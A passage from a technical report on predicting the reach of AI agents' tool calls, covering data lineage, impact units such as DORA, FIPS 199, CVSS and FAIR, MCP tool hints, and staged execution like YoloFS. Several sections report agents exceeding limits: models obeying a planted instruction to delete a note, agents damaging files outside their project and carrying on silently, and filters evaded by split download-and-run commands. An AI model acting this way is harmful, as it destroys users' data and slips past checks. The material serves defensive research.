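A change that passes both checks can still produce wrong results. Suppose the `discount` field has a default of 0, and an agent renames it `rebate`, also with a default. Unless the new schema lists `discount` as an alias, the registry treats this as one removal and one addition, both of which pass. Consumers with the old schema would then read a discount of 0 for every new order.

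The default check also only compares the new schema with the latest version. Kafka may still hold messages in older formats, and a consumer that goes back to read them could fail. Confluent's "transitive" settings compare the new schema with every earlier version.

Checks of this type cover the structure of data, such as field names and types. *Shift schema drift left* (2026) proposes a similar check to run before data pipelines do, and explicitly excludes valid ranges and allowed values. If an agent started recording prices in cents instead of dollars, the change could pass any of these checks as long as the field's name and type stayed the same.

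### How accurate lineage extraction is

A parser can make mistakes even on a few short queries. In Zhang and colleagues' three-view example, the earlier open-source tool SQLLineage listed four columns in `webact` that the view does not have. It also failed to trace the four columns that `info` takes from `webact`, because the query selects them with `*` instead of naming each one. An estimator that relied on this graph could miss that a change to `page` affects `info`. LINEAGEX avoids the error by working out the columns of `webact` first.

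DataHub claims 97–99% accuracy for its parser. The benchmark in *SQL Lineage* used about 9,000 queries and measured the share for which each tool produced any lineage, so that figure may reflect coverage rather than correctness. DataHub tested correctness separately, on small test cases. It also acknowledges that the comparison was not entirely fair, because its parser had the tables' column lists and the other tools did not.

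Unlike SQL parsers, language models can handle scripts that mix several programming languages. *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 50 scripts used at Microsoft and written in SQL, Python and C#. For each output column, a model had to identify the source columns and tables, and the code that transforms them. Experts had worked out the correct lineage of 1,700 output columns by hand.

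| Model | Instructions only | With one example | With one example and an expert's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.418 | 0.673 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4o | 0.284 | 0.654 | 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.355 | 0.623 | 0.734 |

The scores run from 0 to 1. An answer gets 0 if its source columns aren't exactly right, and otherwise gets partial credit for the tables and code. GPT-4.1's best average was 0.767, so it found the exact source columns at least 76.7% of the time, averaged across scripts. The share could be much higher, because an answer with the right columns still loses points if its code is written differently.

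These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The best scores relied on an expert's explanation of how to trace a column in the same script. An estimator analyzing an unfamiliar script would have no such explanation, so the first column of scores better reflects the conditions it would work under.

### Lineage at Meta

Meta (2025) reports that its lineage system covers millions of data assets and combines several methods. Static analysis traces data through program code, but it can report flows through code that never runs. For its data warehouse, Meta parses the SQL that its query engines log. When a log contains only a read or only a write, the system uses job identifiers to match reads with writes.

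Meta also samples data while programs run and compares their inputs with their outputs. If a user enters "Atheist" as their religion and the same word appears in a log, the system records a high-confidence flow. If a program receives two religions and logs only `{count: 2}`, the values don't match, so the system records a low-confidence flow for a person to review.

The system is meant to find where personal data goes, so it keeps doubtful flows that a warning about broken reports might leave out. Such a low-confidence flow would also matter for a schema change, since a program that counts religions would fail if the religion field disappeared.

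Meta first asked each team to report its own data flows, but progress was slow, so it built the collection into shared code libraries instead. It had already spent several years cataloguing its data. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, a 2026 talk by Jha and Aydin, describes a graph that processes billions of arrows. Meta says it measures coverage, but its account gives no figures for coverage, precision or recall, and the graph's size does not show that it is complete.

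### Exports, spreadsheets and notebooks

Lineage usually ends where data leaves the systems that record lineage. An analyst might download `orders` into a spreadsheet whose formulas expect the discount in the sixth column. If an agent drops an earlier column, the next download puts the discount in the fifth column and the formulas use the wrong values.

Notebooks, which mix code and results in one document, can fail in the same way. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) describes how moving data between two Python libraries, from a pandas table to a numpy array, replaces column names with numbers. If the column order later changes, code that reads column 5 will still read whatever is in that position.

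*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) points out that a parser can't determine which columns a stored procedure uses from a query that only calls it by name. The parser needs the procedure's code or a hand-written list of the columns it uses.

Access logs can fill part of these gaps because they record who read the data, whatever program they used. Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse, keeps a year of such records in its more expensive editions. This query lists every account that has read `discount`:

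```
SELECT DISTINCT h.user_name
FROM snowflake.account_usage.access_history h,
  LATERAL FLATTEN(input => h.base_objects_accessed) t,
  LATERAL FLATTEN(input => t.value:"columns") c
WHERE t.value:"objectName"::string = 'SHOP.PUBLIC.ORDERS'
  AND c.value:"columnName"::string = 'DISCOUNT';
```

In the worked example, the log would show the finance report and raise recall from 83% to 100%. It might also include four analysts who each looked at the table once. The estimator would then predict that 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 consumers will break when only six would, so precision would fall from 100% to 60%. Counting only accounts that have read the column several times would remove most of the analysts, but it could also remove a report that runs once a year.

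If every dashboard connects through one shared account, the log shows only that account, not the dashboards. Similarly, a nightly job that exports `orders` to 30 outside customers appears as a single reader. The file-transfer service may log which customers downloaded the file, but it can't show which of them use `discount`.

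## Units: resources, people, money and data sensitivity

Dropping the shop's `discount` column would erase every stored discount, break six consumers of that data and take staff time to repair. These effects are measured in different units, so adding them requires deciding how many lost values matter as much as one broken report. An estimate of reach is naturally a list, with a number or range for each unit.

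If one deletion removes more rows, affects more people and costs more than another, it clearly has the greater reach. But if one affects 10,000 rows and 2 people, and another affects 50 rows and 40 people, which is larger depends on the weight given to each unit. A single score fixes those weights in advance for every action. It also discards information, because a reviewer who sees only "62 out of 100" can't tell whether to call the database administrator or the company's lawyers.

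### Counting resources

Resources include files, rows, machines and anything else a call can change. An estimator should count each type separately, because "one database, 12 tables and two million rows" may describe the same data three times. Collecting identifiers in a set keeps the estimator from counting a resource twice, provided each resource has only one identifier.

The share of items affected is often more informative than the count. Deleting 500 rows from a table of 600 removes 83% of it and would probably disable whatever uses the table, while deleting 500 rows from a table of 5 million removes 0.01% and could be a routine clean-up. The count is more useful when each item matters by itself, since losing 500 medical records harms the same number of patients in a small hospital as in a large one.

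A share also depends on what the estimator divides by. *CARI* (2026) tests attacks by a malicious developer who controls a service that ten other developers' coding agents use. It defines blast radius as the share of those ten agents that the attack compromises. The average for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 98.0%, or 9.8 agents. In a company with 1,000 agents, the same percentage would be 980 agents, but the experiment can't show whether an attack would spread that far. Reporting both the count and the total, as in "500 of 600 rows", avoids the ambiguity.

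### Counting people, and the EU's thresholds

Counting people requires a definition of "affected". The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* sets the detailed criteria. It counts clients as affected if they could not use the service or the incident harmed them in some other way. The count also includes third parties that the client's contract names as beneficiaries.

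An estimator that counts accounts can overcount people, because one person may have two accounts, or undercount them, because a couple may share one.

The regulation groups its thresholds by criterion. These are the ones with numerical limits:

| Criterion | An incident meets it if any of these is true |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | It affects over 10% of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, over 30% of the financial counterparts involved, or over 10% of average daily transactions by number or value |
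| Duration | It lasts over 24 hours, or a critical service is down for over 2 hours |
| Geographical spread | It has an impact in at least two member states |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses exceed, or will probably exceed, €100,000 |

The 10% limit scales with the size of the firm. The European Commission added the fixed limit of 100,000 clients to catch incidents at large firms that harm many people but only a small share of clients. The two limits are equal for a firm with one million clients. A firm with 5,000 clients exceeds the 10% limit when an incident affects 501 of them, while a firm with 20 million exceeds the fixed limit at 100,001, or about 0.5% of its clients.

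An incident that affects critical services is major if it meets at least two criteria, which can include data loss and damage to the firm's reputation. It is also major if it involves malicious access that may lead to data loss. Clients and transactions belong to the same criterion, which prevents the firm from counting the same harm twice. For example, an outage that affects 15% of clients and stops 15% of the usual payments meets only one criterion.

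Most firms must also treat small incidents as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the conditions. A limit on an agent needs a similar rule, because six calls that each delete 90 customers have the same reach as one call that deletes 540.

DORA's thresholds mainly classify incidents that have already happened, though they allow estimates when a firm can't count the clients or transactions. The regulation also uses the first and third criteria in the table to judge cyber threats that have not yet caused harm, so an estimator could apply them to a proposed action. But the thresholds would be poor limits for approving an action, because they determine when a firm must report to a regulator, and most firms would want to stop an agent well before that.

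### Data sensitivity and the high-water mark

One row that contains a password can matter more than a million rows of public prices. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), a US government standard known as FIPS 199, rates information by the potential impact of losing its confidentiality (someone sees it without permission), integrity (someone wrongly changes or destroys it) or availability (people can't use it when they need it).

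| Level | Expected harm | Effect on the organisation's main functions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | They continue, but are noticeably less effective |
| Moderate | Serious | They continue, but are significantly less effective |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | The organisation can't perform at least one of them |

The levels also cover financial loss and harm to people, and only "high" includes deaths or life-threatening injuries.

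A system usually contains several types of information. For each of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the system gets the highest level of any type it contains, which NIST calls the high-water mark. In one NIST example, a power plant's control system holds sensor data and routine office records. The sensor data rates high for integrity and availability, and confidentiality doesn't apply to it. The office records rate low for all three, so the system rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability.

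NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) then takes the maximum again, across the three properties, so the power plant's system is high-impact overall. A footnote explains that the properties depend on each other and that a loss of one usually affects the others.

Taking the maximum avoids double counting, since a file with a name, an address and a diagnosis does not become three times as sensitive. But it also ignores quantity, so a folder with one high-impact file gets the same level as a folder with 10,000 of them. An estimator can show the difference by reporting how many items it found at each level, for example "3 high, 400 moderate, 12,000 low".

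The levels also mean different things in different organisations. Clayton State's *FIPS 199* explains that definitions written for organisations like the army and the CIA do not scale well to a university, so the university wrote its own. *RA-2 Security Categorization*, a copy of a related NIST control, suggests that organisations subdivide the three levels if they want more detail.

FIPS 199 can be used before an action runs because it rates potential harm. However, it rates information and systems, not actions, so an estimator still has to identify which security property the action threatens. For example, deleting a public price list affects its availability, while sharing a payroll file affects its confidentiality.

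### CVSS: damage to the first system and to others

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), or CVSS, rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 separates harm to the "vulnerable system", which contains the flaw, from harm to "subsequent systems". For each, it rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. Earlier versions used a single measure, called Scope, to record whether harm spread. According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming*, users found Scope confusing and hard to measure.

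This split resembles the one between direct and downstream effects, but the boundary is different. FIRST treats a database used only by a smart speaker as part of the speaker's system. By the same reasoning, PocketOS's volume and booking software would probably count as one system, even though the booking failure was a downstream effect of deleting the volume.

CVSS measures how badly other systems are damaged, but not how many, so damage to one system could get the same rating as damage to 500. FIRST also leaves the number of affected customers and the money lost out of CVSS, and advises organisations to consider them separately.

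CVSS bases its scores on expert comparisons rather than a weighted sum of ratings. Its developers sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and used the answers to rank them. The scores therefore indicate an order of severity, so a flaw that scores 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 4.

Anyone who publishes a CVSS score must also publish the ratings behind it, in a short code such as `VC:L/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`. An approval screen for an agent could likewise sort requests by score and show the full list of quantities to the person who decides. The CVSS base score assumes a reasonable worst case, so CVSS can rate a flaw that nobody has exploited.

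### Money and the FAIR model

Money seems to solve the problem of units, because staff time, lost sales and fines all have a price. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a widely used method for making the conversion. It defines risk by how often a loss is likely to happen and how large it is likely to be:

expected yearly loss = loss events per year × loss per event

FAIR divides the loss per event into two parts. Primary loss falls on the organisation directly, such as the cost of restoring a database. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as customers' claims or a regulator's fine. Only some events cause secondary loss. Analysts estimate a range for each input and usually run thousands of simulations to get a range of possible losses.

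For a single tool call, the chance that the call is a mistake can replace the yearly frequency. Suppose a wrong deletion costs $20,000 to repair and has a 10% chance of leading to $300,000 in claims.

- Expected loss if the deletion is wrong: $20,000 + 0.10 × $300,000 = $50,000
- Expected loss if 1% of such deletions are wrong: 0.01 × $50,000 = $500

A wrong deletion would cost either $20,000 or $320,000, and no single deletion would cost $500 or $50,000. A company that could not survive the larger loss needs to see that figure. FAIR is meant for future losses, so it suits an estimate made before a call runs.

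Costs can overlap too. DORA's rules list eight types of cost to add up, including compensation to customers and lost revenue. If a shop refunds $80 for a cancelled order, counting both the refund and the missing $80 sale as costs would count the same loss twice.

A fixed cost per record is a tempting shortcut, but it fails when losses grow more slowly than the number of records. This can happen because a company needs one investigation and one legal team whether it loses 1,000 records or 100,000. In this invented example, ten times as many records cause five times the loss:

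| Records lost | Total loss | Loss per record |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $50 |
| 100,000 | $2,500,000 | $25 |
| 1,000,000 | $12,500,000 | $12.50 |

Applying the $100 per-record figure to a million records would predict a loss of $100 million, which is eight times too high, while applying $12.50 per record to 1,000 records would predict $12,500, an eighth of the correct amount.

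An average also misleads when a few cases account for most of the money. If nine incidents cost $10,000 each and the tenth costs $10 million, the mean is about $1 million, which is about 100 times the typical loss and a tenth of the worst one. An estimator should therefore report a typical figure and a bad case, such as the loss that only one incident in 20 would exceed.

### Scores designed for agents

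*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, presents DamageFlow, a benchmark that attacks agents in test environments such as email and code repositories. It compares the environment before and after each attack, then computes a Blast Radius Score from four components:

- the sensitivity of the affected resources
- the impact of the action on them
- how far the effects propagate
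- the cost of recovery

In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents had the same attack-success rate, 20%, but their Blast Radius Scores differed by a factor of 89. The success rate alone would have made them look equally safe, because it gives an incorrect draft message the same weight as a deleted repository. The factor of 89 depends on how the score combines its components, so it doesn't mean 89 times as many files or dollars. If each agent faced all 80 scenarios, 20% would be only 16 successful attacks, and one or two very damaging ones could explain most of the gap.

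DamageFlow scores changes that have already happened, so its results don't show that anyone could have predicted those scores. It also estimates the damage that a protective layer called BlastGuard prevented, which is closer to what an estimator has to do.

Other tests of agents measure different kinds of harm separately. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) studies agents that analyse data and uses a separate measure for each of three attack goals, because the goals have no common definition of success. It measures hijacking by the furthest of five levels that any unauthorised effect reaches, misleading the user by the error in the answer, and wasting resources by the increase in their use. *HARP* (2026) measures how far an attack's effects spread from the targeted agents to others.

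*SoK* proposes a single risk figure for deciding whether an agent may act:

risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, cascade scope)

Cascade scope is low for an action confined to one user's session and high for one that can affect global settings, critical infrastructure or several customers' systems. Taking the maximum of the three scores gives an action that scores 0.9 for scope and 0.1 for confidentiality and irreversibility the same risk as one that scores 0.9 for all three. The three inputs also start in different units. *SoK* describes confidentiality in bits of leaked information and irreversibility as the cost of restoring the system, so someone has to convert them to a common scale before taking the maximum. Its two case studies assign the overall risk directly, without this conversion, for example 1.0 for a money transfer.

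### One deletion under four rules

Suppose a shop's agent has classified 500 of the shop's 600 wholesale customers as inactive and is about to delete them. The shop has set a limit for each unit, and the last column shows the top of the estimated range divided by that limit.

| Unit | Estimated range | Limit | Top of range ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in all tables | 12,500 to 15,000 | 50,000 | 0.30 |
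| Share of wholesale customers | 83% | 50% | 1.67 |
| People | 900 to 1,400 | 7,000 | 0.20 |
| Cost | $4,000 to $60,000 | $100,000 | 0.60 |
| Impact level | Low to moderate | High | 0.50 |

The row count includes cascades, and its upper figure allows for a trigger that may write 2,500 archive rows. The database has 1,400 contact records, but some probably describe the same person. Restoring a backup would cost about $4,000, while rebuilding the accounts by hand could cost $60,000. The impact level is for availability, because a deletion doesn't disclose any data. Converting "moderate" to 0.50 is arbitrary, since FIPS 199 ranks its levels but doesn't define the distance between them.

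The same estimates lead to different decisions:

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum: stop if the largest ratio is above 1 | 1.67 | Stop |
| Weighted sum: stop if the average ratio is above 0.7 | 0.65 | Run |
| Separate limits: each has its own response | Share is over its limit | Ask the sales manager |
| At least two limits, as in DORA: stop if two ratios are above 1 | One is above 1 | Run |

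The weighted sum lets the deletion run because four modest ratios offset one large one. If the customer share had half the total weight and the other four split the rest equally, the sum would be 1.03 and the rule would stop the deletion. The weighted sum also counts related harm more than once, because rows, people and cost all rise with the number of customers deleted. It can still catch actions that a maximum misses, such as one with a ratio of 0.8 in every unit.

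With these ratios, the maximum and the separate limits always flag the same actions. Separate limits also show which limit an action exceeds, so the shop can choose a suitable response. For example, it could send an action that affects a large share of customers to the sales manager but refuse any action with a high impact level.

The estimates affect the decision as much as the choice of rule does. If nobody had tested the backup, the upper cost estimate might rise to $150,000. Two ratios would then be above 1 and the average would be 0.83, so none of the four rules would let the deletion run unreviewed. But with the original cost estimate, if the estimator divided the 500 customers by all 5 million of the shop's customers, the share would fall to 0.01% and all four rules would let the deletion run unreviewed.

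## How well a tool call's reach can be predicted

All four rules for the wholesale deletion need a range for each unit. How narrow that range can be depends on what determines the call's effects: its arguments, the target's current state, the server's rules, or a program the call starts.

### Four classes of call

| Class | Example | What the estimator needs | Best possible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
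| The arguments name everything affected | Renaming one file by its full path | A specification of the tool | Exact |
| The reach depends on current state | `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, or a `DELETE` with a filter | Read-only queries | Exact at the moment of the query |
| The reach depends on hidden server logic | Deleting a volume whose backups go with it | The server's rules, or a preview from the server | As complete as the rules or the preview |
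| The call runs arbitrary code | `python cleanup.py` or `npm install` | A run on a copy or in a reversible layer | An upper bound, or a record of one run |

A call belongs to the lowest row that applies to it, though its text often suggests a higher one. `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 42` names one customer, so its arguments seem to name everything it affects, but in the earlier example its cascade removed 236 rows. Once the estimator can read the foreign keys, it needs only state queries to predict the same deletion's reach. A call's class therefore depends on both the call and what the estimator knows, and a provider can make its calls more predictable by publishing the rules its server follows.

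### Why no method is exact for arbitrary code

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose `p.py` is a program that only does arithmetic, and an agent runs this script:

```
python p.py
rm report.txt
```

The script deletes `report.txt` only if `p.py` stops. No estimator can always predict the deletion correctly, because it could then determine whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, that is, every property that some programs have and others lack. Deleting `report.txt` is one such property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the letters `rm`, which a simple search can check.

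The theorem rules out a static method that is exact for all programs. A method can still be exact for many programs and return "unknown" for the rest, or it can deliberately overestimate. Consider this clean-up script:

```
import datetime, shutil
shutil.rmtree("cache")
if datetime.date.today().weekday() == 6:
    shutil.rmtree("logs")
```

A cautious analyser assumes that the condition could be true or false, so it lists both folders. The list is too long on six days out of seven, but never too short. If the script took the folder's name from a server's reply, the analyser would have to list everything the account can write to. That upper bound is still correct, and it can be useful. If the agent works in a container with no network access and write access to 40 files, even an unknown program can damage at most those 40.

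A time limit is another way around the theorem. If the agent's tool stops every command after 60 seconds, an estimator can run the command on a copy of the system for 60 seconds and record what changes. But the record describes only that run, so testing the clean-up script on Saturday would not show what it does on Sunday.

### What MCP tools declare about themselves

A tool's developer usually knows more about its effects than an estimator can infer from a call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools, has let developers declare some of this since March 2025. A tool can carry four true-or-false hints, which Model Context Protocol (2026) describes on its blog:

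| Hint | Meaning if true | Value to assume if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | True |

The defaults assume the worst, which is sensible for a safety check. But nobody verifies the hints, and a server can describe a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol therefore requires applications to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server.

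The hints also don't indicate how much a call will affect. They describe the tool rather than the individual call, so a tool that runs any SQL statement has the same hints whether it is about to delete one customer record or 20,000.

This had not changed by the summer of 2026. In March, five proposals for new annotations were open, on subjects such as trust, secrets and unsafe output. A group formed to consider them is also discussing annotations that a server would evaluate at run time, which could in principle reflect a call's arguments. The protocol's 28 July revision changed much of how applications and servers communicate, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints.

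A correct hint can also become wrong when the tool changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertise, two in five of them silently. An estimator should therefore store a copy of each tool's declaration and trigger a new review when that declaration changes.

### How often the hints are present and correct

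Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the declarations of 98,291 tools from MCP's official registry. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and set every hint on each one. Without that publisher, the share was 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all tools were declared destructive. In a smaller sample, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that servers set hints on either all of their tools or none, and that 58.8% of the tools had none.

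These counts measure how many developers fill in the hints, not whether the hints are true. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring accuracy in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They had language models read the source code of tools from 1,000 registry repositories and identify the destructive ones, such as tools that delete data, send messages or move money. They paired 269 of these tools with 41 hosts, the applications and software kits that run agents. In an estimated 5.4% of pairs, the tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive and its server did not request confirmation of the call. Including destructive tools that the initial search had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%.

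These percentages leave out some errors, such as mislabelled tools that do ask for confirmation and harmless tools marked as destructive. They may also count some correct hints as wrong. Two people checked a sample of the labels and disagreed with the models on five of the 56 tools they were sure about. In all five, the models had labelled a reversible or harmless action as destructive.

Even an accurate hint has little effect today. On 39 of the 41 hosts, marking a tool as destructive did not change what happened when the agent called it, and 32 hosts had no approval step by default. Yao and colleagues calculate that if every host required human approval for each tool not marked as safe, the share of destructive pairs that run without approval among the 25 applications would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But for tools that the search had flagged by mistake, the share of pairs that prompt the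 user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and that many false alarms would use up reviewers' attention.

A tool's written description can be as wrong as its hints. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers disclose any changes a tool makes to data, and that registries require the description to match the code before publishing the tool.

### Impact levels that vary with the arguments

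Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe an agent system whose tools declare a level of impact for each call. The tool's author writes a function I(t, p), which takes the tool t and its arguments p and returns 0 for reading, 1 for writing or 2 for deleting. Whoever starts the task sets a ceiling σ on the same scale, and an administrator can set a separate cap c for each tool. A call passes this check only if

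I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c).

With a ceiling of 1, for example, KAIJU blocks a request to delete `/tmp/test.txt`. The language model can't change the ceiling or the levels. It also can't distinguish a blocked call from any other failure, so it can't learn the rule by trying variations.

This improves on MCP's hints because the same tool can have a low level for a harmless call and a high one for a deletion. But the scale describes the kind of change, not its extent, so deleting an entire home directory would also rate 2. For shell commands, KAIJU matches patterns in the text, so it can be misled in the same ways as the command checkers described earlier. The experiments in *KAIJU* measure speed and answer quality, so they don't show how often the levels match what calls do.

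Before a call runs, KAIJU can also send the tool's name and arguments to an outside service, which allows or refuses the call. That service could count the files or rows that match the arguments and refuse the call if the count exceeds a limit.

### Documents and the commands agents run

Some estimates start even earlier, from the instructions an agent will follow. A skill's document explains how to do a task, often with example commands. A registry can scan the document before publishing it, but the agent then writes its own commands.

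In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) compared the commands written in skills' documents with the commands an agent ran after being given them. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 the documents of 40 skills, one skill at a time, and recorded the commands it ran in disposable containers. One skill's run crashed, and the other 39 produced 144 commands. A program then sorted the commands from the documents and the runs into 33 classes of consequence, such as reading credentials or running code from the internet.

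| Command the agent ran | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared word for word in the document | 2 | 1.4% |
| Differed, but its class of consequence appeared in the document | 92 | 63.9% |
| Had a class that appeared in no code block of the document | 50 | 34.7% |

The last row is less alarming than it sounds, because all 50 commands fell into the catch-all class for shell commands that match nothing more specific, and none was more severe than what its document already contained. They came from only 14 of the skills. The sample was narrow because Taneja and Weber chose documents that contained at least one command with a more specific class.

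The catch-all class could still include dangerous commands. In a separate test, Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands without changing their effects. Their program recognised every command wrapped in `bash -c` but missed all three cases where the rewrite downloaded a script in one step and ran it in another. No single step was dangerous, so a program that classifies commands separately cannot detect the risk. Both researchers work for Pheo, which makes the program, and they published these failures alongside their results.

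The study supports scanning documents to find skills that need attention, but not using a document as an upper bound on what the agent will do.

### Language models as effect predictors

A language model can read a script or a tool's source code, so it might predict effects that no rule covers. ToolEmu (2023), an early system, used a language model to imitate tools and invent their replies. Its purpose was to find risky behaviour without building the real tools, so it did not need to forecast how a particular server would respond.

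Even in 2025 and 2026, it is hard to find direct tests in which a model lists what a call will change and someone then runs the call to check. The lineage tests on Microsoft's scripts come close, but they cover only the columns of tables. Models can recognise a destructive tool fairly well, judging by the labels that Yao and colleagues collected. Two models from different companies agreed on 89% of the tools, and the final labels matched people's judgement on 51 of 56. But the models had each tool's source code, which an agent that calls a remote server normally lacks, and they only had to answer yes or no.

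A model that can recognise a destructive call may still make it. Some tools refuse to delete anything unless the call includes `confirm=true`. In another of Yao and colleagues' tests, a list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete an extra note. The instruction did not mention the confirmation setting, but the models added it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts. The five models tested were inexpensive, and one never attempted the extra deletion. A setting that the model can fill in itself does not provide an independent prediction of the call's effects.

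### YoloFS and the record of file damage

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, to study what happens when predictions fail. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and the rest described weaknesses. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so the percentages below don't show how often agents cause damage.

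In 42% of the 207 cases, the harm was outside the project the agent was working on, in system files, personal files or secrets. An estimator that looked only at the project folder would have missed that harm. In the reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Filters that checked a command's text were a factor in 52 of the 290 reports. Blocking `rm` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file, and a filter that allows a familiar program may let through an argument that makes it write files or run other code.

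YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built in response, lets a command run and shows what it changed:

1. When a command opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and directs the changes there. The original stays as it was.
2. YoloFS records every creation, deletion and renaming in a journal, and the agent sees the files as if the changes were real.
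3. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed.
4. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own.

Staging of this kind adds little overhead. In tests on a one-gigabyte file, read and write speeds stayed within about 2% of the ordinary file system's.

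To test it, the researchers designed 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that formats code, also did hidden damage. They gave the tasks to four agents without YoloFS, and none reliably prevented the damage. Claude Code and Copilot each avoided it once, by examining the program and asking the user. Gemini let it happen in nine tasks and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked for permission every time, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command, and it didn't mention the hidden effects when it asked.

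With YoloFS, Claude Code undid the damage itself in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them.

| Where the damage was hidden | Tasks | Corrected by the agent with YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| In one readable script | 3 | 2 |
| In a script that a Makefile calls | 3 | 2 |
| Behind at least three levels of scripts | 2 | 2 |
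| In a compiled program without its source code | 3 | 2 |

Each row has only two or three tasks, so small differences mean little, but the results show no sign that better-hidden damage was harder to correct. This makes sense, because a list of changed files looks the same whether a short script or a compiled program changed them.

The results without YoloFS are more surprising. The two successes came on a task with several levels of scripts and a task with a compiled program. No agent found the problem in the three tasks that each had one readable script, though the whole project was at most 26 lines long. The information was available, so the agents probably didn't look for it or didn't recognise what it meant. The test didn't ask for a prediction, and a model that had to list a command's effects before running it might do better. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer recent.

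In the three tasks that the agent didn't correct, it saw the changes but thought they were intended. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal for a deployment. An accurate list of effects doesn't help if the reader misjudges what the task was supposed to do.

### What staged execution can't cover

The case for staging is strong for files and databases, because staging measures effects instead of predicting them. It therefore needs no specification of each program and works for arbitrary code. It can also find what static analysis misses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested deliberately vulnerable servers, and running them in a sandbox exposed all seven JavaScript servers that a static analyser had missed. Those misses may be due more to the analyser's support for JavaScript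 than to static analysis in general.

Staging an action on a copy of a system fails when the effect leaves that system. An agent can at most hold an email in a queue, which reveals the recipients but not their replies. In a negotiation, the agent needs the reply and can't get one without making a real offer.

Payments have a similar problem. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that books a trip with a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. An estimator could predict the effect of each booking perfectly and still approve both, even though they cost €1,600 together. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. An estimator therefore has to add up the costs of a task's pending calls before any of them runs. Some providers make this easier by offering price quotes or temporary reservations.

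Even the number of payments can be uncertain. If the connection drops after the agent submits a payment for an invoice, the agent may not know whether it went through. Trying again could pay the invoice twice, and requesting a refund could return money that never left the account. An estimate of "one payment" is reliable only if the provider recognises repeated requests, for example by a unique identifier.

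Staging a program's file changes doesn't protect secrets, because once a program with network access has read a key file, discarding its changes doesn't make the key secret again. YoloFS therefore pauses a command and asks the user when the command tries to read a path that needs permission. By default, these paths include the user's home directory. The user can turn an answer into a rule for later reads, so nobody has to list every sensitive path in advance. But if the user allows a read by mistake, the disclosure can't be undone.

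### How to score a fair test

In a fair test, testers would draw calls from the logs of real agents and have someone other than the estimators' developers sort them into the four classes. Each estimator would produce its estimate before the call ran. The testers would then run the call on an instrumented copy of the system, compare the copy's state before and after, and count every change within a boundary they had set in advance. Calls whose effects depend on time or chance would need several runs.

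The right score depends on the form of the answer:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A list of affected items | Precision and recall |
| A number | q-error, with underestimates and overestimates reported separately |
| An upper bound | How often the true number exceeds it, and how many times too large it is otherwise |
| "Unknown" | The share of calls that get this answer |

Adding 1 to the estimate and to the true number avoids dividing by zero when a call affects nothing. The share of "unknown" answers matters because an estimator could get a perfect score by answering only the easy calls. The testers should also include two simple baselines, one that always answers "one item" and one that always answers "everything the credential can reach". The second never underestimates if the list of permissions is complete, so a useful upper bound has to be much tighter.

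The results also need a separate line for each class. These invented figures compare an estimator that reads only the call's text with one that can also query the target:

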